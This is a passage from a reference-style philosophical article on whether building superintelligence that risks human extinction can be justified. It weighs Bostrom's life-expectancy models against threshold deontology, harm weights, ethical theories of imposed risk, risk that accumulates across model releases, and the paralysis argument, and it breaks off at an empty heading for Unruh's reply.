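Even a flawless experiment could not show that the intuition is morally mistaken. Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. If one of a woman's goals is never to kill a child, she achieves it when she refuses to give a vaccine that might kill one. Before calling her biased, we would have to show that she ought to care only about the number of children who survive. The psychologists assume from the start, without trying to establish it by experiment, that acts and omissions are morally equivalent when intentions and outcomes match. They rely on Bennett and on utilitarians such as Peter Singer for this assumption.

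Bennett argues that the distinction turns out to be trivial once someone defines it. For instance, there are many more ways of not doing a thing than of doing it. John has only a few ways of suggesting the dressing to Lendl, but he has countless ways of not warning him. Bennett thinks the number of ways can't matter morally, and he says much the same about whether the person moves. His argument seriously challenges anyone who defends the doctrine by pointing to cases. Ritov and Baron reasonably complain that philosophers who appeal to intuition are assuming it is reliable, which is the point in dispute. But Quinn, Woollard and Scheffler offer reasons for the distinction that go beyond intuitions about cases, and a survey of students can't refute those reasons.

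Psychological evidence can weaken an argument that rests on intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of respondents chose to save the 200. They offered a second group the same options, described by how many people would die, and only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 would die. People mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size, and the wording affects whether they see an outcome as a loss or a missed gain. Some critics suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is an illusion of this sort, in which a death we cause looks like a loss and a death we fail to prevent looks like a missed gain.

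Kamm answers with a case in which everyone involved is healthy and stands to lose their life. A plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours, and a driver is taking five people to hospital for protective antivenom. He can get there in time only by running over a person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to kill the one. Colombo concedes more to the critics. He regards the distinction as a useful guide to who is especially responsible for a harm, reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or vaguely described ones. Building superintelligence is a highly unusual and vaguely described case. On Colombo's view, someone instinctively horrified by the developers' gamble should not put too much trust in that reaction, even if the same instinct is sound in the cases about jeeps and boulders.

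### Bostrom's calculation

Some advocates of faster AI development reject the distinction outright. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that letting people die by blocking AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". This goes further than Rachels, who compared a killer with a bystander who also wanted the child dead, whereas supporters of a halt don't want anybody to die of cancer. And if deaths from delay are murder, then deaths from a rogue AI are presumably murder too when someone knowingly took that risk. The accusation therefore gives no reason to prefer either course, and choosing between them requires an estimate of how many deaths each would lead to.

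Bostrom makes the most careful attempt at such a comparison. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 800 million over 13 years, which equals the expected deaths from a 10% chance of killing everyone. But many people who die in a given year are old, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill the young, and superintelligence might not prevent all deaths from other causes. So he compares years of life instead. He considers only the interests of people now alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective.

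His first model allows only two options, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine will hold everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Call the chance of failure x. Launching then increases life expectancy if

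(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. On these assumptions, a person who wanted only to live as long as possible should prefer a 90% chance of immediate death to never having superintelligence.

The break-even risk of 97% depends heavily on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a smaller benefit, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop. The condition becomes (1 − x) · 60 > 40, and the break-even risk falls to one in three. The same method gives the benefit needed to offset a given risk. To offset a 10% risk of extinction, superintelligence would have to raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 40/0.9, or about 44. To offset Irving's 50%, it would have to double it to 80. So on the outcome-based position, about four and a half extra years of life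 would be enough to justify a 10% risk of extinction, which most people would find appalling.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6% with 1,400 years of remaining life and to 66.7% with 60 years.

### Waiting for safer AI

Delaying the launch is an alternative to launching now or never. Waiting may be worthwhile if safety research is making AI less dangerous, but some people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch. Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 50% and that researchers reduce it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by five percentage points, which more than outweighs a 2.5% chance of dying first. Once the risk is down to 10%, another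 year lowers it by only one point, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Bostrom calculates that the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk would be 50% × 0.9^9.4, or about 19%.

Faster research generally shortens the wait because the danger soon becomes small. Very slow research can also shorten it, because waiting then does little to reduce the danger. If researchers reduce a 50% risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is best in the model.

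Bostrom then adds three complications. He counts each future year for 3% less than the one before, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and assumes that additional years become less valuable the more a person already has. The third complication makes people cautious about risking the years they can expect anyway. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. The table shows the best delay in each version if researchers reduce the risk by a tenth each year.

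| Version of the model | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and better life | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With discounting, better life and risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

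Discounting matters more than these delays suggest. At 3% a year, the 40 years people have now are worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 years only about 33. With those values, the first model's break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and research isn't reducing it, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching. The case for accepting very high risks therefore depends on people caring almost as much about life in the year 3000 as about life next year.

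In a later model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. On that assumption, it is often best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also points out that the best launch date varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, while those who are young and comfortable would do better with a later one.

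None of these models includes a term for who causes a death, so someone who holds the strict position could accept every figure in the table and still say that nobody may impose a 19% chance of death on 8 billion people. Someone who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing, and cares only about outcomes, could also accept the figures and support a long halt, because the figures leave out everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

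### Bostrom's answers to his critics

Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to delay it might drive the work into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. He also sets aside the question of which arrival date would most reduce existential risk. His main result is that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, which he calls "clear" in one published copy of the paper and "plausible" in the other.

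On the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. He expected people to quote the calculation as a reason to speed up, whatever warnings came with it. Bostrom agreed that this might happen. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but thought it was worth working out because it could be one part of a more plausible view. He added that concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's parents an earlier one.

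Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they aim to benefit their present citizens than as if they value everyone who might ever live equally. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction.

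In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years, and that hardly anyone would agree to the second. Bostrom denied that the model was meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's table is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said it shows only that, given its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and that it leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed.

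More importantly for the asymmetry, Bostrom also conceded that there may be reasons to regard a lottery in which someone kills a random part of the population differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the outcomes were exactly parallel. Someone who cared only about expected outcomes could not say this. Bostrom is leaving room for a moral difference between killing people and allowing something that kills them, and he treats AI development as a case of allowing. That may be a fair description of a government that declines to ban AI, but it is much less convincing for the companies building it.

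## The middle position: imposed harm counts for more, but not without limit

Few opponents of the outcome-based position think it would be wrong to kill one person to save billions. Kant came close to that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that no one may ever intentionally kill an innocent person. They add that other philosophers allow people to break such constraints, especially when nothing else would avoid a catastrophe.

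Philosophers in the second group hold threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology. In the encyclopedia's stock example, a hidden nuclear device will kill many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. A threshold deontologist might forbid the torture if it would save two lives but permit it if it would save a thousand. In *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, Cook (2017) attributes the view's popularity to its fit with common sense, which forbids most murders but would allow one that prevented a million others.

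Someone who holds this view can agree with Häggström that developers need much more than a slight surplus of benefits over harms. She can also agree with Bostrom that a halt might allow so many deaths that building would be permissible. To decide which of them to side with, she has to say how much more weight doing harm should get than allowing it.

### Fixed thresholds and harm weights

A fixed threshold is the number of lives at which the rule against killing stops applying. A harm weight, written k, is the number of allowed deaths that count as much as one death caused. The two can look alike because, if either is 1,000, nobody may kill one person to save 900, but anyone may kill one to save 1,100.

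A fixed threshold and a weight lead to different conclusions when there are more victims. Suppose someone can save 1,100 people only by killing 900. The number saved is above the fixed threshold, so if only totals matter above it, she may kill the 900 for a net saving of 200 lives. If each death she causes instead has a weight of 1,000, she would have to save more than 900,000 people.

Threshold deontologists disagree about how to reason once the threshold has been passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions simply weighing the consequences, and weighing them while still giving extra weight to what the agent does. The choice hardly matters in most moral dilemmas, because they never reach the threshold, but it is decisive for AI. Bostrom's 62 million deaths a year are far above a threshold of a thousand lives. Anyone who used that threshold and then simply weighed the consequences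 would accept the same risks as someone who never believed in the constraint. Giving extra weight to harm the agent does still makes a difference when billions of lives are at stake.

### Whether a threshold is arbitrary

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that nobody can explain why it should be at one number instead of another. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. Threshold deontologists think Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. If the change comes at Act 27, they need to explain why saving 26 people wasn't enough. Act 27 saves one more person than Act 26, but every act saves one more than the act before it, so this doesn't explain why the change comes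 there.

Some philosophers reply that a wise person would judge each case on its merits. Ellis considers this a bluff, because judgement requires considerations that can be compared. In his example of speeding, we can't say exactly when a driver may break the limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital, but we know what to compare, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver is trying to save one. By contrast, a deontologist thinks murder is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, and Ellis doesn't see how anyone could weigh that kind of wrongness against a number of deaths.

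The law professor Larry Alexander found a stranger problem. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. It seems permissible to pull one more person into danger and then kill an innocent person to save all 1,000. Defenders could exclude dangers that people create to reach the threshold, but they would need a reason for the exception.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a reply to Alexander, argues that the more stringent obligation always wins. The duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save when few lives are at stake and less stringent when many are, and the threshold is the point where the two are equal. On this account, the threshold is not an extra rule that deontologists invented to escape counterexamples. This explains why there is a threshold but not where it is, and the chapter accepts that someone still has to define stringency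 without assuming the answer.

Ellis doubts that a deontologist can justify even a rough range for the limit on AI risk. This is a harder challenge than explaining the exact figure, where a regulator could accept some arbitrariness. She might be unable to say why the limit should be 1% instead of 1.1%, and still have good reasons for rejecting 20%.

### Whether a weight turns rights into prices

A harm weight fits the idea of competing obligations because it measures how much more stringent one obligation is than the other. Critics object that it also allows a large enough benefit to justify violating a right. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, warns against treating murder as just one item in a list of evils, even the worst one. If it were, someone could defend ten thousand murders on the grounds that they would prevent a hundred thousand. With a harm weight of 10, the murders committed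 and those prevented would balance exactly.

The economist Amartya Sen's work suggests a similar complaint. If the threshold rises in proportion to the wrong done, threshold deontology may give the same verdict in every case as a form of consequentialism in which agents give extra weight to their own wrongs. A critic could then say that the middle position is the outcome-based position with more weight on imposed harm.

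Cook replies that deontologists arrive at the number differently, by first asking how serious a constraint is and only then how bad the consequences must be to override it. He uses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's comparison of the constraint to a dam that holds back all the water until the level reaches the top. He also quotes Nagel's suggestion that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent a very large evil, such as fifty deaths. Cook reads this as a ratio of about 50 to 1, and doubts that anyone who set the ratio at 70 to 30 or 80 to 20 would still be a deontologist.

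Threshold deontologists can also exclude or discount some kinds of benefit. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) describes Moore as holding that averting horrors does more to justify a wrong than making people very well off. On this view, a developer could appeal to the cancer deaths that AI would prevent, but making healthy people happier would do less to justify the risk.

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina add moral constraints to cost-benefit analysis using mathematical threshold functions, which determine when an act that infringes a constraint is permissible. They think that moderate deontology fits most people's intuitions but is imprecise, and that these functions make it precise.

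Nagel's figure of fifty may be too high for AI, because he was discussing deliberate killing and no developer intends a catastrophe. He thinks an absolute ban can cover only what people deliberately do to others. He also accepts, as an approximation, the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing deaths as a side effect if the objective is important enough. But he doesn't excuse people merely because they had another aim. He says that pilots who bomb a village to kill the guerrillas in it have slaughtered the civilians too.

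### Applying a weight to Bostrom's figures

Bostrom's first model, which has no harm weight, compares 40 years of remaining life without superintelligence with 1,400 years if a launch succeeds. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, people gain 1,360 years with probability 1 − x and lose 40 with probability x. A weight of k multiplies the loss, because the developers would have caused it. Developers may then build if

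(1 − x) · 1360 > k · x · 40

which means that the highest permitted risk is 1360 / (1360 + 40k). Bostrom does not use such a weight, and the limits that follow are this reference's own arithmetic. They depend on several assumptions:

- The only options are to launch now or never.
- A failed launch kills everyone at once, and a successful one certainly gives everyone the longer life.
- Developers do all the harm in a catastrophe, and people who halt AI only allow the deaths that continue.
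- Missing an extra year of life is a harm, as bad as losing a year one already expected, before the weight applies.
- A year is equally good before and after superintelligence, and people who don't exist yet don't count.
- It makes sense to multiply a constraint by a probability. Not everyone agrees, since a duty not to kill does not by itself settle how much risk of killing is permissible, according to *Absolutist AI* (2023).

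The table gives the highest permitted risk for three versions of the benefit. In the second row, which uses Bostrom's 3% discounting, people stand to lose about 18.2 present years and gain about 14.4. The k = 50 column uses Nagel's number.

| Life left if the launch succeeds | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 77% | 40% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 7.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
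| 60 years | 33% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Even someone who thinks that killing one person is as bad as letting a hundred die should accept a one-in-four chance of killing everyone if the benefit is 1,360 years, but she should refuse any chance above one in 200 if the benefit is 20 years.

The limit depends only on the number of extra years divided by k, the weight given to harm, so halving the benefit has the same effect as doubling the weight. Someone who gives harm a weight of 68 and expects medicine to conquer ageing, adding 1,360 years of life, will accept the same one-in-three risk as someone who gives harm no extra weight and expects only 20 extra years. Although they disagree about the ethics of killing, they would choose the same limit because 1,360 divided by 68 is 20.

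The formula can also give the weight that a proposed limit implies. Aaronson's 2% limit implies a weight of about 1,700 if the benefit is 1,360 years, but only about 25 if it is 20 years. The limit of 0.001% per century in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treated as a limit on a single launch, would require a weight of about 3.4 million for a benefit of 1,360 years, or about 50,000 for 20 years. Hardly any threshold deontologist would accept a weight that high. The *Overview* bases its argument on the permanence of extinction, so it does not need such a weight.

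### A one-year delay

A government is more likely to consider delaying AI for a year than banning it for ever. About 62 million people would die during that year, which is about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, the delay breaks even when

k · (reduction in the chance of universal death) · 8.2 billion = 62 million

With k = 1, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points. With k = 10, the required reduction is only 0.076 points, and with k = 100 it is less than 0.008. These figures are again this report's own calculations. They assume that every death counts equally, that the delay pushes back all of AI's benefits by exactly one year, and that it causes no other harm. Counting an 85-year-old's death the same as a younger person's is fair only if AI would have restored old people to youth.

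The assumption that AI would prevent every death favours building. If AI could prevent only half of them, the break-even reduction would be half as large. The chance that the launch fails also lowers the break-even reduction, because a system that kills everyone would not prevent any cancer deaths.

In Bostrom's example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as a tenth of the remaining risk is above the break-even figure. If the population and the death rate stay the same, someone with k = 1 would wait about 18 years, until the risk was down to 7.6%, and someone with k = 10 would wait about 40, until it was down to 0.76%. During the extra 22 years, about 1.4 billion people would die whom AI might have saved, while the expected deaths from AI would fall by about 560 million. A weight of 10 implies that the extra wait is worthwhile, so anyone who finds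 that appalling has a reason to choose a lower weight.

Bostrom's own answer for these figures was 9.4 years, mainly because he assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would be 205 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, although most people alive today will die late in that period or after it. His model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting.

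### When both sides are catastrophic

Threshold deontologists usually imagine a small wrong that would prevent a disaster. With AI there may be a disaster either way. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a chance y that a war or pandemic will soon kill everyone, that a successful launch would prevent it, and that the launch itself has a chance x of killing everyone. If both dangers would come true, people die whatever anyone decides, so we can leave those cases out. Building saves people with probability (1 − x) · y and kills people who would otherwise have lived with probability x · (1 − y). Developers may build if

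y / (1 − y) > k · x / (1 − x)

The odds of the background catastrophe must be more than k times the odds of the AI catastrophe. If the AI risk is 10%, the background risk must exceed 10% with k = 1, about 53% with k = 10 and about 92% with k = 100. A large enough forgone benefit can therefore cross the threshold, but even with a modest weight such as k = 10, developers who run a 10% risk need to show that humanity would probably perish without them.

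If we counted the deaths of people who would have died anyway in full, a weight of 10 would never permit a 10% risk, even when the alternative to a 90% chance of survival was certain death for everyone. Someone might object that killing a dying person is still killing, but some deontologists already make an exception for people who are about to die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rescuer may cut the rope to a falling climber who would otherwise drag the rescuer down too. The students in Ritov and Baron's study similarly accepted more deaths from a vaccine when it killed only children whom the disease would have killed.

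The permission not to help may also have a threshold. People are normally allowed to refuse large sacrifices for strangers, but some philosophers think this permission ends when refusing would have terrible enough results. On this view, if AI could prevent 62 million deaths a year, supporters of a halt could not defend it merely by saying that nobody has to help. They might have to fund other medical research or safer kinds of AI. But a duty to save people does not by itself permit killing others in the process, so developers would still have to satisfy the weighted test.

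### Speculative benefits

The calculations above assume that people get the full benefit whenever the launch doesn't kill everyone. Suppose instead that a safe superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and would otherwise leave their lifespans unchanged. The expected gain then falls from 1,360 years to 136, and with k = 10 the highest permitted risk falls from 77% to 25%. Raising k to 100 while keeping the full benefit would lower the limit by the same amount.

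Nagel would demand more than this. He thinks we should keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The benefits Bostrom hopes for are weighty enough but far from certain. Nagel was writing about the Vietnam War, and he feared that once officials could justify atrocities by their results, they would ease their consciences by speculating about future freedom and prosperity. AI companies face a similar temptation, because the people who estimate the benefits also stand to profit from them.

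Developers could reply that Nagel's test applies to killings that are certain, whereas the danger from AI is as speculative as the benefit. If their critics may count a 10% chance of extinction that nobody can verify, it seems unfair to disregard a 10% chance of a cure for ageing. Giving harm extra weight already favours the potential victims, and requiring near certainty only for benefits would favour them a second time. The most natural defence of that requirement is that the people making the estimates are biased, but that is a reason to get the estimates from somebody else.

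## Whether a rule against doing harm covers uncertain harm

Most of the cases philosophers use to defend the doctrine of doing and allowing involve a certain death. For example, the man on the road dies if the rescuers drive on. A developer who releases a powerful AI system may kill everyone or nobody, so anyone who applies the doctrine to AI has to say how it treats a chance of killing. Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights can be and still violate those rights. He raised the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called rights side constraints.

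He did not think the natural-rights tradition had an answer. In that tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, even though the loss is trivial. If a woman values her life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death also costs her a penny on average. But if nobody may impose even that much risk on her, nobody may drive down her street. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) estimates that society tolerates about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles. A rule against imposing any risk would ban all of these vehicles, while a rule against only those acts that are certain to kill would allow people to play Russian roulette with others' lives.

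In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics blogger Decker defends AI development by arguing that deontologists can hardly oppose it without hypocrisy, because they risk running somebody over when they drive to work and giving people the flu when they talk to them. He adds that once deontologists argue about which probabilities to believe, they have accepted consequentialism. The first point is correct but limited. Even a ban on risking human extinction would be impossible to obey because, as Häggström notes, crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

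Decker's second point doesn't follow. Someone who thinks nobody may impose more than a one-in-a-million chance of death on a stranger is using a number, but she isn't weighing the risk against the benefits. She can drive to work and still object to drunk driving, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. But she has to explain what is wrong with imposing a risk and why she sets the limit where she does.

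### What a risk does to the person who bears it

A gunman who fires at someone and misses has clearly acted wrongly, but it is harder to say what he has done to his target. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that the gunman has restricted her autonomy. While the bullet is in the air, one step to the left would be fatal, so she has fewer safe options, even if she never finds out. Oberdiek uses this loss as the basis for a right against being put at risk. The idea fits AI fairly well, because people who want to avoid a rogue superintelligence would have no safe place to go.

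In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) doubts that restricting people's options is what makes it wrong to shoot at them. A victim of attempted murder would complain that someone had tried to kill her, and hardly mention that she had lost the option of stepping to the left. Placani also imagines a gunman who shoots at a woman in a coma. He cannot restrict her movements, since she makes none, but he still wrongs her. On Placani's view, he harms her by shooting at her, whether or not he hits her, because treating a person as a target damages her interest in dignity.

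The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argued that calling a risk of harm a harm is circular, since a risk is always a risk of something else. Placani replies that there are two harms. When a gunman fires at someone, the insult to the victim's dignity happens then, and the wound may or may not follow.

Placani defends this conclusion only for risks that people impose without consent and with the intention of causing harm. She distinguishes them from the risks created by Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anybody got hurt. AI developers are more like Martin than the gunman. A developer who wants to cure cancer and takes great care over safety does not obviously treat anyone as a target. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks may damage dignity too, but she doesn't say which ones do.

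Another approach is to ask what would make a risk acceptable. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson started from a right not to be put at risk by other people, which can be overridden under certain conditions. He proposed that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition because the people it endangers may also drive, and even those who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. A rich man who raced through a village for fun would violate it.

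Hansson's proposal explains why the driving objection fails, and the explanation doesn't require an exact probability of harm. It also makes the size of a risk only part of what determines whether imposing it is acceptable. A handful of companies can endanger 8 billion people by building superintelligence, and hardly any of those people could impose a comparable risk in return. The system might still work to everyone's advantage if its benefits were large and widely shared, but a developer could not show this by pointing out that people accept the risks of driving.

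### Setting a threshold

Many deontologists hold that an act that might violate a constraint is permissible only if the probability that it does so is below some threshold. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney points out that this view invites the same complaint as a threshold number of lives. If a 27% chance of breaking a promise is acceptable, it is unclear why a 28% chance makes the act wrong.

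Tarsney tries to derive the figure. He imagines having tickets to a big game when he may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If keeping promises is an absolute duty, breaking one is worse than any outcome that involves no duty, and keeping one is better. He should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. Painting beats the game by this test once the chance that he promised reaches 50%. At 40% it doesn't, because going to the game is then more likely to give him a result at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon.

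This is a reason to choose 50% over another number, but 50% is a poor limit for killing because the test would not rule out an AI system with a 40% chance of killing everyone. Someone who holds the strict position would need a further principle to reject such a system.

Setting a single limit on the probability of all harms has another defect. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that brings a modest benefit but carries a chance of killing one person, just below the limit under which one may ignore the risk. As you are about to press it, you learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You should obviously reconsider, so a sensible limit must fall as the possible harm grows.

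*Absolutist AI* proposes a rule with this feature. Some philosophers would round small probabilities down to zero, which Barrington (2022) calls discounting in *Deontological decision theory*. *Absolutist AI* instead rounds the expected amount of wrongdoing. If we rounded to the nearest whole killing, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one pedestrian would count as zero, and the benefits could justify taking it. The same chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected killings. The expected number would round to zero only if the chance were below about one in 16 billion.

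Rounding the totals also deals with trivial differences in danger. Suppose two acts both carry a risk too large to ignore, but the slightly riskier one would cure billions of headaches. Rounding lets us treat the two risks as equal and cure the headaches, whereas discounting small probabilities would always require us to choose the smaller risk. But we still have to choose how coarsely to round, so the problem of arbitrariness returns.

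### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a problem that arises wherever the threshold is set. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. If he is doing it on purpose, you may shoot him in their defence. If he has no idea of the danger, you would be killing an innocent man, which an absolutist forbids. If you may shoot only when you are at least 95% sure that he is culpable, and you are 96% sure, then you may shoot.

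Suppose a second skier on another slope threatens ten other people. You are 96% sure that he is culpable too, and whether one man is culpable is independent of whether the other is. The rule lets you shoot each man when his case is considered separately. But the probability that both are culpable is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which is below the threshold, so the rule forbids you to shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that a deontologist should not combine the probabilities in this way. Constraints protect individuals, so you owe each skier a justification for shooting him. You can tell each one that you were 96% sure he was a murderer, and shooting somebody else as well does not weaken that justification. Courts reason like this when they convict each defendant on the evidence against him, even though they know that some of the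 people they convict are innocent.

This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks the combined risk of many such shootings matters morally, beyond the 4% chance that each man is innocent. If you shot 100 such skiers, you would expect to kill four innocent people, and the probability of killing at least one would be about 98%.

A deontologist who isn't an absolutist could avoid the problem by multiplying a harm's weight by its probability. If killing an innocent person counts as 50 deaths, a shot with a 0.04 chance of doing so counts as 2 deaths and saves ten people. Shooting both men counts as 4 deaths and saves twenty, so if each shot is justified, shooting both is too.

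Sergio Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should not work out how wrong a risky act is by multiplying the wrongness of killing by the probability that the act will kill. His reason is that people who lack knowledge have different actions open to them than they would if they knew everything. Someone who knows that a lever will drop a rock on a man can choose to kill him. Someone who has no idea what the lever does can choose to pull it and see what happens. She may be reckless in pulling it, but she isn't in a position to choose to kill him.

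If Tenenbaum is right, we cannot calculate a limit on AI risk by applying a harm weight to a 10% chance of extinction. But we still have to compare risks somehow. A developer who could easily cut the chance of killing everyone from 10% to 1% clearly ought to do it, and multiplying the harm by its probability explains why simply. Tenenbaum has to explain it through separate duties of care and rules about recklessness, which may be closer to how people ordinarily judge dangerous conduct but are much less precise.

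### Risk that builds up over many releases

AI developers face a version of the skier problem every time they release a new model. Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI, and sets his own at 2% for AI development as a whole. He thinks a risk of that size is worth taking because AI might save humanity from the many other things that could wipe it out.

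Häggström warns against applying the 2% limit to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. After 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk of extinction, humans would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk from 35 releases down to 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. A company would also have to know how much of the total its rivals had already used.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply about the skiers does not apply to AI releases, because every release puts the same people at risk. Each skier faces only one shot, and aiming at the second man does not increase the danger to the first. By the thirty-fifth release, each person at risk can complain that the companies have together given her a more than even chance of death. A concern for individuals therefore supports adding up the risks.

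The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent 2% risk. If the 2% instead reflected a single doubt about whether current methods could produce a murderous system at all, surviving the early releases would be evidence that they could not, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. Developers cannot rely much on this, because each new model is usually more capable than the last, and the safety of a system too weak to take over the world is weak evidence that one capable of doing so would be safe.

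### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think that anyone who applies the doctrine to uncertain harm faces a much larger problem. They argue that it would forbid almost everything people do. Their argument has six premises:

1. Almost anything a person does is liable to change who is born. A driver on her way to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.
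2. The people born as a result will cause harms and benefits that the driver cannot foresee, as will their descendants. Some will kill pedestrians, and others will save lives. She has no reason to expect more harm if she drives than if she stays at home.
3. If she drives, she does the harms that follow. If she sits still at home, she merely allows whatever harms occur.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than reasons to do an equal amount of good. Kagan pointed out that the doctrine of doing and allowing needs this second claim. Rescuers who crushed the man on the road would actively save five people, so it isn't enough to say that killing is worse than letting die.
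5. Reasons to bring about a benefit are no stronger than reasons to let one happen. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for someone else who will save five, you should leave it.
6. When people don't know what will happen, they should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.

It seems to follow that the driver should stay at home. Suppose her trip would eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others. With a harm weight of 10, the deaths she causes count as 1,000, which outweighs the 100 lives she saves. If she stays at home, roughly as many people die, but she only allows those deaths. Her groceries are far too small a benefit to make up the difference. Even saving a child's life would not be enough, because the child's survival would have even larger unforeseen effects on later generations.

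MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice that earn you a dollar each time you roll them. If you get less than the average score, you save a life. Otherwise, you kill somebody. Most deontologists would say you must not roll. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that everyone takes gambles like this all day long, so deontologists ought to do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd and gives deontologists a reason to revise their principles.

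### Unruh's reply

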